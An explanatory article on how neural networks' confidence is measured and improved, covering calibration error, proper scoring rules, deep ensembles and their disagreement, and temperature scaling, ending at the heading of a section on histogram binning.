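# Deep Ensembles and Held-Out Calibration: How They Estimate a Neural Network's Confidence and What Data They Need

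## What a confidence estimate claims and how it is checked

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and computes a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer, and that probability is its confidence, meaning its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. A clinic might accept a diagnosis with confidence 0.99 and pass one with confidence 0.6 to a doctor. This makes sense only if diagnoses with confidence 0.99 are wrong about once in a hundred times.

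Neural networks are often less accurate than their confidence implies. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a newer 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) report in *V-ECE* that later designs have only partly corrected this overconfidence. The two standard remedies are deep ensembles and held-out calibration. A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks of the same design, whose probabilities the user averages. Held-out calibration corrects a single trained network using labelled examples not used in its training. To judge either remedy, one first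 needs to know exactly what a confidence of 0.8 means.

### Calibration over a population

A model is calibrated when, for every value p, the answers it gives with confidence p are correct a fraction p of the time:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

If a network is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 0.8 confidence should be right. Guo and colleagues define the probability of being right over the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which means over a population of cases, so a claim of calibration is meaningful only if that population is specified. A single prediction cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated, because its answer is either right or wrong.

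A network's calibration can also differ from one setting to another. Suppose a network reads scans from two clinics and gives 1,000 answers with 0.8 confidence at each, getting 900 right at the first and 700 at the second. Across both clinics, 1,600 of the 2,000 answers are right, so the network is perfectly calibrated at 0.8. But the pooled results alone don't show that it is underconfident at the first clinic and overconfident at the second.

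With more than two classes, calibration can apply to the top answer's probability alone or to the whole probability vector. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a driverless car whose classifier chooses between "no creature", "person" and "animal". The outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1) both have a confidence of 0.9, but the car should probably behave differently when the remaining 0.1 is the probability of a person. Calibration of the top answer doesn't distinguish between these outputs. Calibration of the whole vector requires that, among all inputs that receive (0.9, 0.1, 0), the three classes occur in exactly those proportions.

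A model with a calibrated probability vector also has a calibrated top answer, but a model can have a calibrated top answer, and calibrated probabilities for each class taken alone, without having a calibrated vector. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a model that outputs the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 equally often. When the output is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the classes occur with frequencies 0, 0.7 and 0.3. When it is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), they occur with frequencies 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The second class is given probability 0.6 in both cases and occurs 0.6 of the time on average, so checking the top answer reveals no error, even though the first output gives probability 0.1 to a class that never occurs with that output.

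Checking the whole vector takes far more data, because the number of possible vectors grows quickly with the number of classes. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) calls this infeasible with even four or five classes. It proposes a compromise that conditions on the predicted class as well as the confidence, so that predictions of "cat" at 0.8 confidence and "dog" at 0.8 confidence must each be right 80% of the time. Most measurements on neural networks concern only the top answer, and "calibration" without a qualifier usually refers to this.

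### Calibrated and useless

Calibration alone does not make a confidence estimate useful. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a model that outputs 0.5 for every image in a set that is half dogs and half cats. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its outputs don't help distinguish dogs from cats. Any predictor that always outputs the base rate, the overall frequency of the outcome, has the same problem. If a network is right on 80% of its inputs and attaches 0.8 to every answer, its confidence is calibrated but doesn't help a doctor choose which answers to check.

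Such a predictor cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. This ability, often called discrimination, depends only on the order of the confidences. A network that gave 0.99 to all its right answers and 0.98 to all its wrong ones would separate them perfectly, but it would still be grossly overconfident if half its answers were wrong. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 1 for this network and 0.5 for the constant predictor.

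### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule takes both properties into account. It assigns a loss to each pair of predicted probability and outcome so that reporting the true probability minimizes the expected loss. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. The two rules in general use, log loss and the Brier score, are both strictly proper. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the class that occurred. The Brier score takes the squared difference between each class's predicted probability and its outcome, coded as 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others, and adds up these squares. With only two classes, many authors count just one of the squares, which is the convention used for the figures below.

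If an event's true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 both have 0.25. The expected log loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.611 for the forecast of 0.7, 0.693 for 0.5 and 0.765 for 0.9. The penalty for overconfidence grows quickly as the forecast rises above 0.9, since log loss has no upper limit, and a confident mistake can dominate the average.

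Any proper score splits into two parts. The first is a calibration error, which compares each prediction with the frequency of the outcome among all cases that received that prediction. The second depends on how well the predictions sort cases into groups with different outcomes, a property forecasters call sharpness. In the cats-and-dogs example, always predicting 0.5 gives a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. A network that outputs 0.9 for whichever animal it picks and is right 80% of the time has a calibration error of 0.01 (0.1 squared) and a remainder of 0.16. Its Brier score is therefore 0.17, which makes it a much better predictor than the constant 0.5 even though it is miscalibrated.

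Berta and colleagues express the calibration part in a form relevant to held-out calibration, as the drop in expected loss from the best possible relabelling of the model's outputs. In the example, this relabelling replaces 0.9 with 0.8, and the score falls from 0.17 to 0.16. Relabelling cannot reduce the remaining 0.16, because it gives the same new value to any two images with the same output. A lower log loss or Brier score therefore does not prove better calibration. Vaicenavicius and colleagues make this point against earlier work that used such scores as evidence of calibration, and add that two proper scores can rank the same models differently.

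Engineers usually train classifiers by minimising log loss, but the resulting networks can still be overconfident. The true probabilities minimise the expected log loss over the population, whereas training minimises the loss on a finite set of examples. Once a network classifies nearly all of those examples correctly, raising its confidence can reduce the loss on them further, whether or not its accuracy on new cases justifies the increase. Guo and colleagues observed this late in the training of a 110-layer network, when its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on the same images got worse.

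### Expected calibration error

The most widely used measure of calibration alone is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One groups predictions of similar confidence into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. For 1,000 predictions in three bins the sum might look like this:

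| Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.024 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | | | | ECE = 0.059 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. All three points would fall below the diagonal, which indicates that the model is overconfident.

The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. If the accuracy in the lowest bin were 0.65 instead of 0.55, the three-bin ECE would still be 0.059, but putting all 1,000 predictions into one bin would give 0.039, because underconfidence at the bottom would offset part of the overconfidence above. The same cancellation happens inside every bin. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it, and that in a contrived case it can completely hide an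 error of 0.49. They also measured the effect on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using a network whose confidences they had already corrected on 20,000 held-out images. On 25,000 further images, they found a root-mean-square calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins. Using finer bins, they found that the true error was at least twice that.

Using more bins doesn't solve the problem when data are scarce, because sampling noise pushes the ECE estimate upward. Accuracy in a bin fluctuates around its true value, and since ECE adds absolute gaps, chance deviations in different bins don't cancel. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 20 predictions in each bin, all near 0.8. The accuracy in a bin will typically miss 0.8 by about 0.07, so the ECE will be about 0.07 even though the model has no calibration error. With 2,000 predictions per bin, it will be about 0.007. In the table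 above, chance alone would produce roughly 0.014, so most of the 0.059 is real. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) quantifies the trade-off in tests for miscalibration. When the miscalibration is small and the bins are already fine enough to resolve it, the strength of the test's signal is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of bins, so using four times as many bins halves it.

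The ECE is harder to measure reliably when current language models report their confidence in words or round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that most of GPT-5.2's reported confidences on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, were clustered at a few values such as 90, 95 and 100. Small changes in the bin edges then move many answers from one bin to another, and the ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between using 10 bins and using 20.

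Some proposed repairs choose the bins so that each holds the same number of predictions. Others use as many bins as they can while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. No method works for every population. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a proof of this for the squared form of ECE: if a model's outputs fill an interval around 0.5, then for any estimator there is some population on which the estimator's average result is off by at least 0.125, however large the sample. The proof uses populations in which accuracy jumps erratically as confidence changes. Good estimates are possible when the gap between accuracy and confidence varies smoothly. Chatterjee and Barber's own method sorts the predictions by confidence, without bins, and averages the products of neighbouring errors, so that the chance part of each error tends to cancel.

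An ECE is hard to interpret without the number of bins and the number of test examples, and a difference of 0.01 between two methods may mean very little. Reporting a proper score alongside the ECE guards against preferring a model that is calibrated only because its predictions are almost uninformative.

### Noisy outcomes and limited knowledge

A confidence of 0.6 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome. For example, a smudged digit could be a 1 or a 7, and more training examples would not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, as when a network must classify a disease that appeared only three times in its training data, and more data would reduce it. A single probability does not show how much of each kind is present, and a model can be calibrated even if nobody knows the proportions. The distinction matters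 more for ensembles, because disagreement between separately trained networks is meant to indicate epistemic uncertainty.

The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than their names suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention because the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the model and the features it receives. For example, the smudged digit's ambiguity is irreducible only if no sharper photograph is available.

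### The data behind the number

Data are used at four stages: training, validation or calibration, testing, and deployment. Engineers fit the network's weights on training data and use held-back labelled validation data to choose settings such as the length of training. They may also use held-back examples, called the calibration set, to fit a correction to the network's probabilities. Labelled test data are used only to measure the result. Deployment data are the cases the model meets in use, for which labels may arrive late or not at all. Guo and colleagues allow the validation set to serve as the calibration set too, and assume that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. An ECE computed on test data applies to deployment only if deployment data also come from that distribution.

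A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network is used on and the data used for training or calibration. It can take three forms. In input shift (covariate shift), the mix of inputs changes while the relation between an input and its label stays the same. This change in mix can undo calibration by itself. In the example of the two clinics, if the second clinic's share of the answers at 0.8 confidence grows from half to four fifths, accuracy on those answers falls to 0.74, although nothing has changed within either clinic.

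Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, while the examples within each class look the same as before. For example, a network calibrated for a population in which 10% of patients have a disease might give a scan a 0.5 probability of showing the disease. On a ward where half the patients have the disease, the correct probability for the same scan is 0.9, by Bayes' rule.

In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, for instance when doctors adopt a new diagnostic threshold and the same scan gets a different label. The scans may look the same as before, in which case unlabelled deployment data cannot reveal the change, and only new labels can show that the old confidences no longer hold.

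## How a deep ensemble produces a confidence estimate

Researchers had long combined separately trained networks to improve accuracy. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the deep ensemble as a way to estimate uncertainty. The paper presented it as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over a network's weights instead of a single setting and are harder to build and slower to train.

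### The 2016 algorithm

For classification, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a network that outputs a probability for each class, and a proper scoring rule, usually log loss, as its training loss.
2. Make M copies of the network and give each copy its own random initial weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, shuffling the examples into a different random order each time.
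4. For a new input, run all M networks and average their probabilities: p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(y | x).

If three members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the ensemble predicts "cat" with confidence 0.7, the average of the three. The ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average of its members' confidences, and it is below that average whenever the members predict different classes.

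The members differ only in their random starting weights and the shuffled order of their training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the data, but it made the results worse. An optional step, adversarial training, adds copies of the training inputs that are slightly changed in the direction that raises the loss. Adversarial training helped on handwritten digits, but on photographs of house numbers its benefit faded as the ensemble grew, and later work has mostly left it out.

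On ImageNet, a single network had an error rate of 22.2% and a log loss of 0.959. An ensemble of five reduced these to 19.1% and 0.809, and an ensemble of ten to 18.7% and 0.789, so most of the gain came from the first five networks. Computation and storage grow in proportion to M, since each member must be trained and stored separately and must process every new input. Engineers can run the members in parallel, which saves time but not computation.

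### Regression and learned variances

In regression the output is a number, such as a house price, and an ordinary network predicts only that number. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give each network a second output, so that it predicts a mean μ and a variance σ². They then train it on the log loss of a normal distribution with that mean and variance. For a true value y this loss is, up to a constant,

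½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term penalises a variance larger than the errors justify, and the second penalises a small variance when the error is large. If the squared errors on some kind of input average 4, the loss is lowest at σ² = 4, so each network can learn how noisy the outcome is for different inputs.

The ensemble's prediction is an equal mixture of the M normal distributions, with this mean and variance:

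μ\* = (1/M) Σ μₘ

σ\*² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ\*)²

The variance of the ensemble's mixture is the average of the variances its members predict plus the variance of their means. For example, if two members predict means of 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the mixture has a mean of 12 and a variance of 1 + 4 = 5.

A common shortcut is to train ordinary networks on squared error and use the spread of their predictions as the variance. This omits the noise term. If all five networks predict 12, the estimated variance is zero, even if the true values often differ from 12 by several units. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this on a data set of songs and their release years. Intervals that should have contained 80% of the test values contained only 20%. On Boston house prices, five networks trained on squared error had a log loss of 17.28 and ten had 10.61, while a single network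 with a learned variance had 2.55. An ensemble of five networks with learned variances did slightly better, at 2.41.

### Splitting the average into noise and disagreement

A similar split is available for classification, using entropy as the measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a prediction is H(p) = −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for two classes is 0.693 nats. For any ensemble,

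entropy of the average = mean member entropy + disagreement

Disagreement here is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each member's prediction to the ensemble's, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) explains that it is also a mutual information. If someone picks a member at random and draws a class from its probabilities, the disagreement is how much we would learn about the class, on average, from knowing which member was picked.

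Two ensembles with the same confidence can differ completely in this respect:

| Members' probabilities for class A | Average | Entropy of the average | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

On the usual reading, the members' mean entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement among them estimates epistemic uncertainty. If the members disagree strongly about a scan, a clinic might hope that more training data would settle the diagnosis. High mean entropy suggests that the scan itself is ambiguous.

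Disagreement also has a meaning that doesn't depend on this reading. If we replace entropy with 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, the disagreement term becomes the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows that this variance is exactly the amount by which the ensemble's Brier score improves on its members' average score. In the first row of the table, the ensemble's Brier score is 0.5 whichever class occurs, counting the squares for both classes. One member scores 0.02 and the other 1.62, an average of 0.82, so the ensemble improves on the average by 0.32, which equals the variance. The ensemble gains nothing when its members all agree, and it never scores worse than their average, though it can score worse than the best member.

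### Why disagreement might measure ignorance

The case for treating disagreement as epistemic uncertainty rests on three premises:

- Training from different random starts produces networks that compute different functions.
- Where training data are plentiful, all these functions have to fit the same labels, so they agree.
- Where data are scarce, the training loss does not favour one function over another, so they differ.

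If all three hold, disagreement among the members on an input is a sign that the training data did not determine the answer. People usually want the converse as well, so that they can trust an answer on which the members agree. This requires the further premise that nothing except the data makes the members agree.

The premise about different functions needed testing because two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the output. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) therefore compared both the weights and the predictions of three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks from different starts had almost orthogonal weight vectors and disagreed on labels much more often than snapshots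 from a single training run did. Fort and colleagues also sampled networks around one trained network, for example by switching off random units or adding random noise to the weights. Some of these samples had weights far from the original network's, but their predictions were still similar.

The networks were then shown photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in the training data. Disagreement was 0.384 between independent runs and 0.153 between snapshots of one run. It ranged from 0.034 to 0.155 for three ways of sampling around one solution.

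Networks trained from different starts end at different weights. A straight line between two sets of trained weights crosses a region of high loss, but earlier work had found curved paths between them along which the loss stays low. The common picture of trained networks sitting in separate valleys of the loss is therefore only partly right. Fort and colleagues confirmed that these paths exist and found that the predictions change along them even though the loss hardly does. Many different functions fit the training data about equally well, whether or not a region of high loss separates them.

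The initial weights contributed more to this variety than the order of the examples did. Ensembles that save computation by sharing most of their weights between members can lose nearly all of this variety. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared four separately trained digit classifiers with four members of BatchEnsemble, a method that creates each member by making small changes to one shared set of weights. The separate networks disagreed substantially, while the BatchEnsemble members hardly disagreed, even on unfamiliar images. Ordinary precautions against overfitting, such as early stopping, may also make members more alike, according to *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025).

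In a climate forecasting study, ensemble members disagreed less when they were trained on more data. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained ensembles of 100 networks to predict El Niño up to 24 months ahead in simulated climate records. They tested three ensembles on 1850–1949. Members disagreed most in the ensemble trained only on that period, less in the one trained on data up to 2024, and least in the one trained on data up to 2098.

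The premise that members differ where data are scarce is the weakest of the three, since nothing in the algorithm compares a new input with the training inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, makes this point and concludes that users must check the behaviour empirically. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already found an exception when they showed letters to an ensemble trained on handwritten digits. Disagreement was high for letters that looked unlike any digit, but the members agreed about the letter "I", which looks like a 1, because they had all learned the same rule from the same data and applied it to an image where it was wrong.

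### The Bayesian reading

Bayesian inference would make the argument more rigorous. It assigns each possible setting of the weights a posterior probability, proportional to the setting's prior probability times the probability that the network with those weights gives to the training labels. The ideal prediction is the average of the predictions from all settings, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The spread of these predictions measures exactly how much uncertainty remains after seeing the training data, given the network design and the prior.

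Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described their method as non-Bayesian. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is true and tries to find it, whereas an ensemble combines models and can do better when none of them is true. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) responded that an ensemble is an approximate Bayesian average. The posterior of a neural network has many separate peaks. Common Bayesian approximations describe the region around one peak, while an ensemble takes one sample from each of several peaks.

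Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, state the assumptions under which this holds for regression. Engineers often add a penalty on the squared weights to the training loss, which is equivalent to assuming a normal prior centred on zero. Each trained network then sits at a local peak of the posterior. If one replaces the whole posterior with L equal spikes at these peaks,

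q(θ) = (1/L) Σ δ(θ − θₗ),

the ensemble's formulas for the mean and variance follow exactly. Here θ stands for the weights, θₗ for the weights of one trained network, and δ for a spike of zero width.

The approximation is crude because the spikes leave out the other settings of the weights around each peak that fit the data almost as well. As a result, the ensemble can seriously understate epistemic uncertainty. Hoffmann and Elster replace each spike with a narrow normal distribution, which adds a term to the variance. McAfee and Barnes note that even an infinitely large ensemble would not converge to the true posterior, because every member would still be at a peak. One variant, anchored ensembles, pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero, which brings the result closer to Bayesian inference. But according to McAfee and Barnes, methods with stronger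 theoretical guarantees have not beaten plain ensembles in practice.

The Bayesian interpretation plausibly explains why averaging several distinct solutions works better than exploring one of them thoroughly, but it does not guarantee the right amount of disagreement among the networks on a particular input.

### Whether one larger network would do as well

Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement adds anything to the individual members' own uncertainty. If disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs, it should be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, even when the members are, on average, equally uncertain about both. They trained ten ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then tested them on the original test images and on new or altered images of the same classes.

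Members disagreed more on the unfamiliar images, as earlier studies had found. But when Abe and colleagues compared images with the same mean member uncertainty, the difference shrank to a few percentage points or was not statistically significant. Mathematically, a larger difference could have remained, because two members that predict probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are each fairly certain but disagree strongly. Exact Bayesian inference, which is possible for simpler models, did show more variance on unfamiliar data at the same level of noise. Abe and colleagues conclude that one should not treat ensemble members as true samples from a posterior.

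They also compared an ensemble of four networks with a single wider network that had nearly the same Brier score. For each image, they measured how much each improved on one small network. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test images and 0.76 on a newly collected set, about what one would expect from two ensembles of matching performance. The ensemble was helping on the same images as the wider network. Ensembles and single networks that performed equally well on familiar data also scored about the same on shifted data.

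An ensemble still outperforms a single network the size of one of its members, and Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training one larger network to match the ensemble is not always easy. They also limit their claims to large neural networks, and expect that other kinds of ensembles might behave differently. Their results mainly count against using disagreement between members as a separate detector of ignorance.

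The El Niño forecasts, however, are evidence that disagreement can add information beyond mean member entropy. As the simulated climate warmed, disagreement rose along with the forecast errors, even where mean member entropy responded only weakly. Abe and colleagues looked for this pattern in photographs and did not find it. Whether disagreement adds information seems to depend on the task, so a user would have to compare it with mean member entropy on labelled data from their own task.

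### Graph networks whose members agree

In an ensemble of graph neural networks, something other than the data can make the members agree. These networks work on linked nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule or the junctions of a road network. In the most common type, each layer updates a node by combining its values with those of its neighbours, a process called message passing.

Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested standard five-member ensembles of graph neural networks on eight data sets. They measured the relative increase in the probability given to the true label when an ensemble replaces a single network. In computer vision the increase is typically about 20%. (The ImageNet log losses above imply 16% for five members and 19% for ten.) For graph networks it was below 1% in classification and usually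 about 5% in regression. The largest increase was roughly 14%, but it varied widely between runs. Ten-member ensembles gave almost the same results.

Even the small gains in regression came mostly from better predictions of the mean. Vieira and colleagues combined the ensemble's mean with the variance of one randomly chosen member, and this did nearly as well as the full ensemble on two of three data sets. The ensemble was worse calibrated than a single network on two of the three.

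The worst failure was on a road network, where the task was to estimate traffic speeds at unmeasured points. A baseline that predicted the same normal distribution everywhere had a log loss of 1.37, compared with 2.51 for a single graph network and 2.39 for the ensemble. The networks predicted speeds more accurately than the baseline, but they were so overconfident that their log loss was higher, and averaging them reduced it only slightly.

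The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. If they had converged on the same weights, averaging their weights into one network should have worked at least as well as using a single member, but it generally did worse. Fort and colleagues compared predictions because networks with different weights might still compute nearly the same function.

Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to message passing, which tends to make the predictions for neighbouring nodes similar. At the labelled nodes, all members match the labels, so they agree. If no member's predictions change much from one node to the next, the members cannot move far apart at the nodes in between. When the members fit the labels exactly, this gives a bound:

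V ≤ (ρ − E) / λ

V is the variance between members, summed over all nodes. The roughness of a set of predictions is the sum of the squared differences between predictions at linked nodes. ρ is an upper limit on the members' average roughness, and E is the lowest roughness possible for predictions that fit the labels. λ is small when some unlabelled nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones.

Suppose three junctions lie in a row, and the two at the ends have labels of 0 and 1. If a network predicts z for the middle junction, the roughness is z² + (1 − z)². Its minimum is 0.5, at z = 0.5, and λ is 2. If the members' average roughness is at most 0.52, the variance of their middle predictions is at most 0.02 / 2 = 0.01. The standard deviation between members is therefore at most 0.1, whatever the true speed at the middle junction.

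Low disagreement at an unlabelled node may therefore result from the network's design and be a poor measure of how much can be learned from the data. But this problem can be avoided on graph data. On the road network, a Bayesian version of the same kind of network had a log loss of 1.32, slightly better than the constant baseline. The bound does not explain why the Bayesian version did so much better than the ensemble.

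### Disagreement in larger networks

Disagreement also tends to fall as networks grow. Kirsch trained networks of increasing width on handwritten digits. Accuracy stayed about the same, but disagreement fell on both digits and unfamiliar images.

Kirsch's proposed explanation is that a wide network averages over many internal units, much as an ensemble averages over its members. He first shows that explicit averaging has this effect. When he divided 24 image classifiers into groups and averaged within each group, larger groups disagreed less because their averages were approaching the same value. He hypothesizes that something similar happens inside a single wide network, but says that other explanations could also fit his results.

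Smaller disagreement can still be useful for ranking inputs. In the digit experiment, uncertainty scores from wider networks were slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing, even though the average scores for the two groups were closer together. But a fixed cut-off, such as sending every case with disagreement above 0.1 to a doctor, would flag fewer cases after a switch to a wider network.

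*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured how fast disagreement between ensemble members falls as language models grow. In several families of models, disagreement about the next piece of text was proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. A model ten times larger would therefore show 17% to 37% less disagreement. The error that the members share fell faster, with exponents between about 0.17 and 0.33, so disagreement made up a growing share of the avoidable error even as it shrank. That share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text is for even a perfect model.

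The same study found that models with a longer shared training history before they branched disagreed less, in a predictable way. This limits methods that save compute by producing several variants of one trained model.

A larger share of avoidable error does not guarantee that ensembling will help more in every kind of model. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) found that ensembling diffusion models, which generate images, improved image quality less as the individual models got stronger, and eventually made it worse.

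Mean member entropy is usually read as the noise in the data, but it also includes any ignorance that all the members share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a language model that ignores the preceding text and always predicts each word with its overall frequency. Five copies of it would have zero disagreement, so the entropy split would assign all of their uncertainty to mean member entropy. Yet most of that uncertainty would disappear if the models used the preceding words.

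## How held-out data is used to correct a network's confidence

Labelled examples can expose a mistake that all the networks in an ensemble make, which comparing the networks with one another cannot do. Suppose a network's answers with 0.9 confidence are right only 75% of the time on examples it did not train on. A user can then report 0.75 instead, without knowing why the network was overconfident. Held-out calibration is a procedure for making such corrections.

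In all held-out calibration methods, engineers train a network f, freeze its weights, and run it on the calibration set. They then fit a simple function g that converts the network's outputs into probabilities that agree better with the labels. The corrected prediction for a new input x is g(f(x)). Since g needs only the outputs, the procedure also works for a model whose weights the user cannot see. The training examples are a poor substitute for the calibration set because a network can classify nearly all of them correctly, which makes a confidence close to 1 look justified even if it is less accurate on new inputs. Calibration sets are usually small, so engineers choose a g with few parameters or a restricted shape.

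### Rescaling the logits

Many of these functions act on the logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes before it turns them into probabilities. With two classes, a network can produce a single logit z, and the probability of the positive class is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Platt scaling, which Platt introduced in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, the support vector machine, replaces this with

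q = σ(az + b)

The numbers a and b minimise log loss on the calibration set. A value of a below 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and b shifts them all towards one class. For example, with a = 0.5 and b = −0.2, a logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.88.

With K classes there are K logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities: softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Guo and colleagues compared three ways of extending Platt scaling to this case:

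| Method | Corrected probabilities | Parameters | With 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | softmax(z / T) | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | softmax of aₖzₖ + bₖ for each class k | 2K | 200 |
| Matrix scaling | softmax(Wz + b) | K(K + 1) | 10,100 |

Vector scaling gives each class its own factor and shift. In matrix scaling, W is a K × K matrix, so the new logit for "cat" can also depend on the old logit for "dog". Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T. For the logits (4, 2, 0) it has this effect:

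| T | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The first class keeps the highest probability at every temperature, so the network's answer and its accuracy do not change. All three probabilities approach 1/3 as T grows, and the highest approaches 1 as T approaches 0.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that a higher temperature makes a classifier's prediction more uncertain on every input, unless all classes were already equally likely. This holds for entropy and most other reasonable measures of uncertainty. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear function of the logits that never changes the classifier's answer, so a more flexible correction with the same guarantee has to be nonlinear.

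Temperature scaling can be done with the probabilities of all the classes, without the logits. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results gives the same output as dividing the logits by T and applying the softmax.

### Choosing the temperature

T is usually set to the value that minimises log loss on the calibration set. This value is easy to find because the loss is convex in 1/T, so a search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Suppose a two-class network favours its answer by a logit of 2 on every input, a confidence of 0.88, but is right only 73% of the time. The best temperature is then 2, since σ(2/2) = 0.73. On real data the logits vary, so the best T is a compromise across inputs. Mattei and Loureiro show that this T makes the average log loss on the labels equal to the average entropy of the corrected predictions.

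The idea has been traced to the statistician D. R. Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same parameter, written as 1/T, to test whether a set of probabilities was calibrated. A value of 1 means that no rescaling is needed. A value below 1 means that the probabilities vary too much, and one above 1 means that they vary too little. Medical researchers still use versions of this test.

Temperature scaling uses the same loss as training but is much less likely to overfit, because it adjusts only one number and uses examples the network wasn't trained on. It can still go wrong if the network makes no mistakes on the calibration set. The loss then keeps falling as T approaches 0, so the fit pushes every confidence towards 1. This is right if the network never makes mistakes, but more often the calibration set was too small to contain one. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents the correction from raising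 confidence.

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, instead choose T so that the average confidence on the calibration set equals the accuracy. They compared this rule with minimising log loss on eight combinations of an image classifier and a data set. Minimising log loss gave temperatures between 1.07 and 2.14, and matching confidence to accuracy gave 1.16 to 2.28. All were above 1, so every network had been overconfident. The two rules reduced ECE by nearly the same amount. For one network on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 19.9% to 5.3% with log loss and to 4.8% with matching.

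### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

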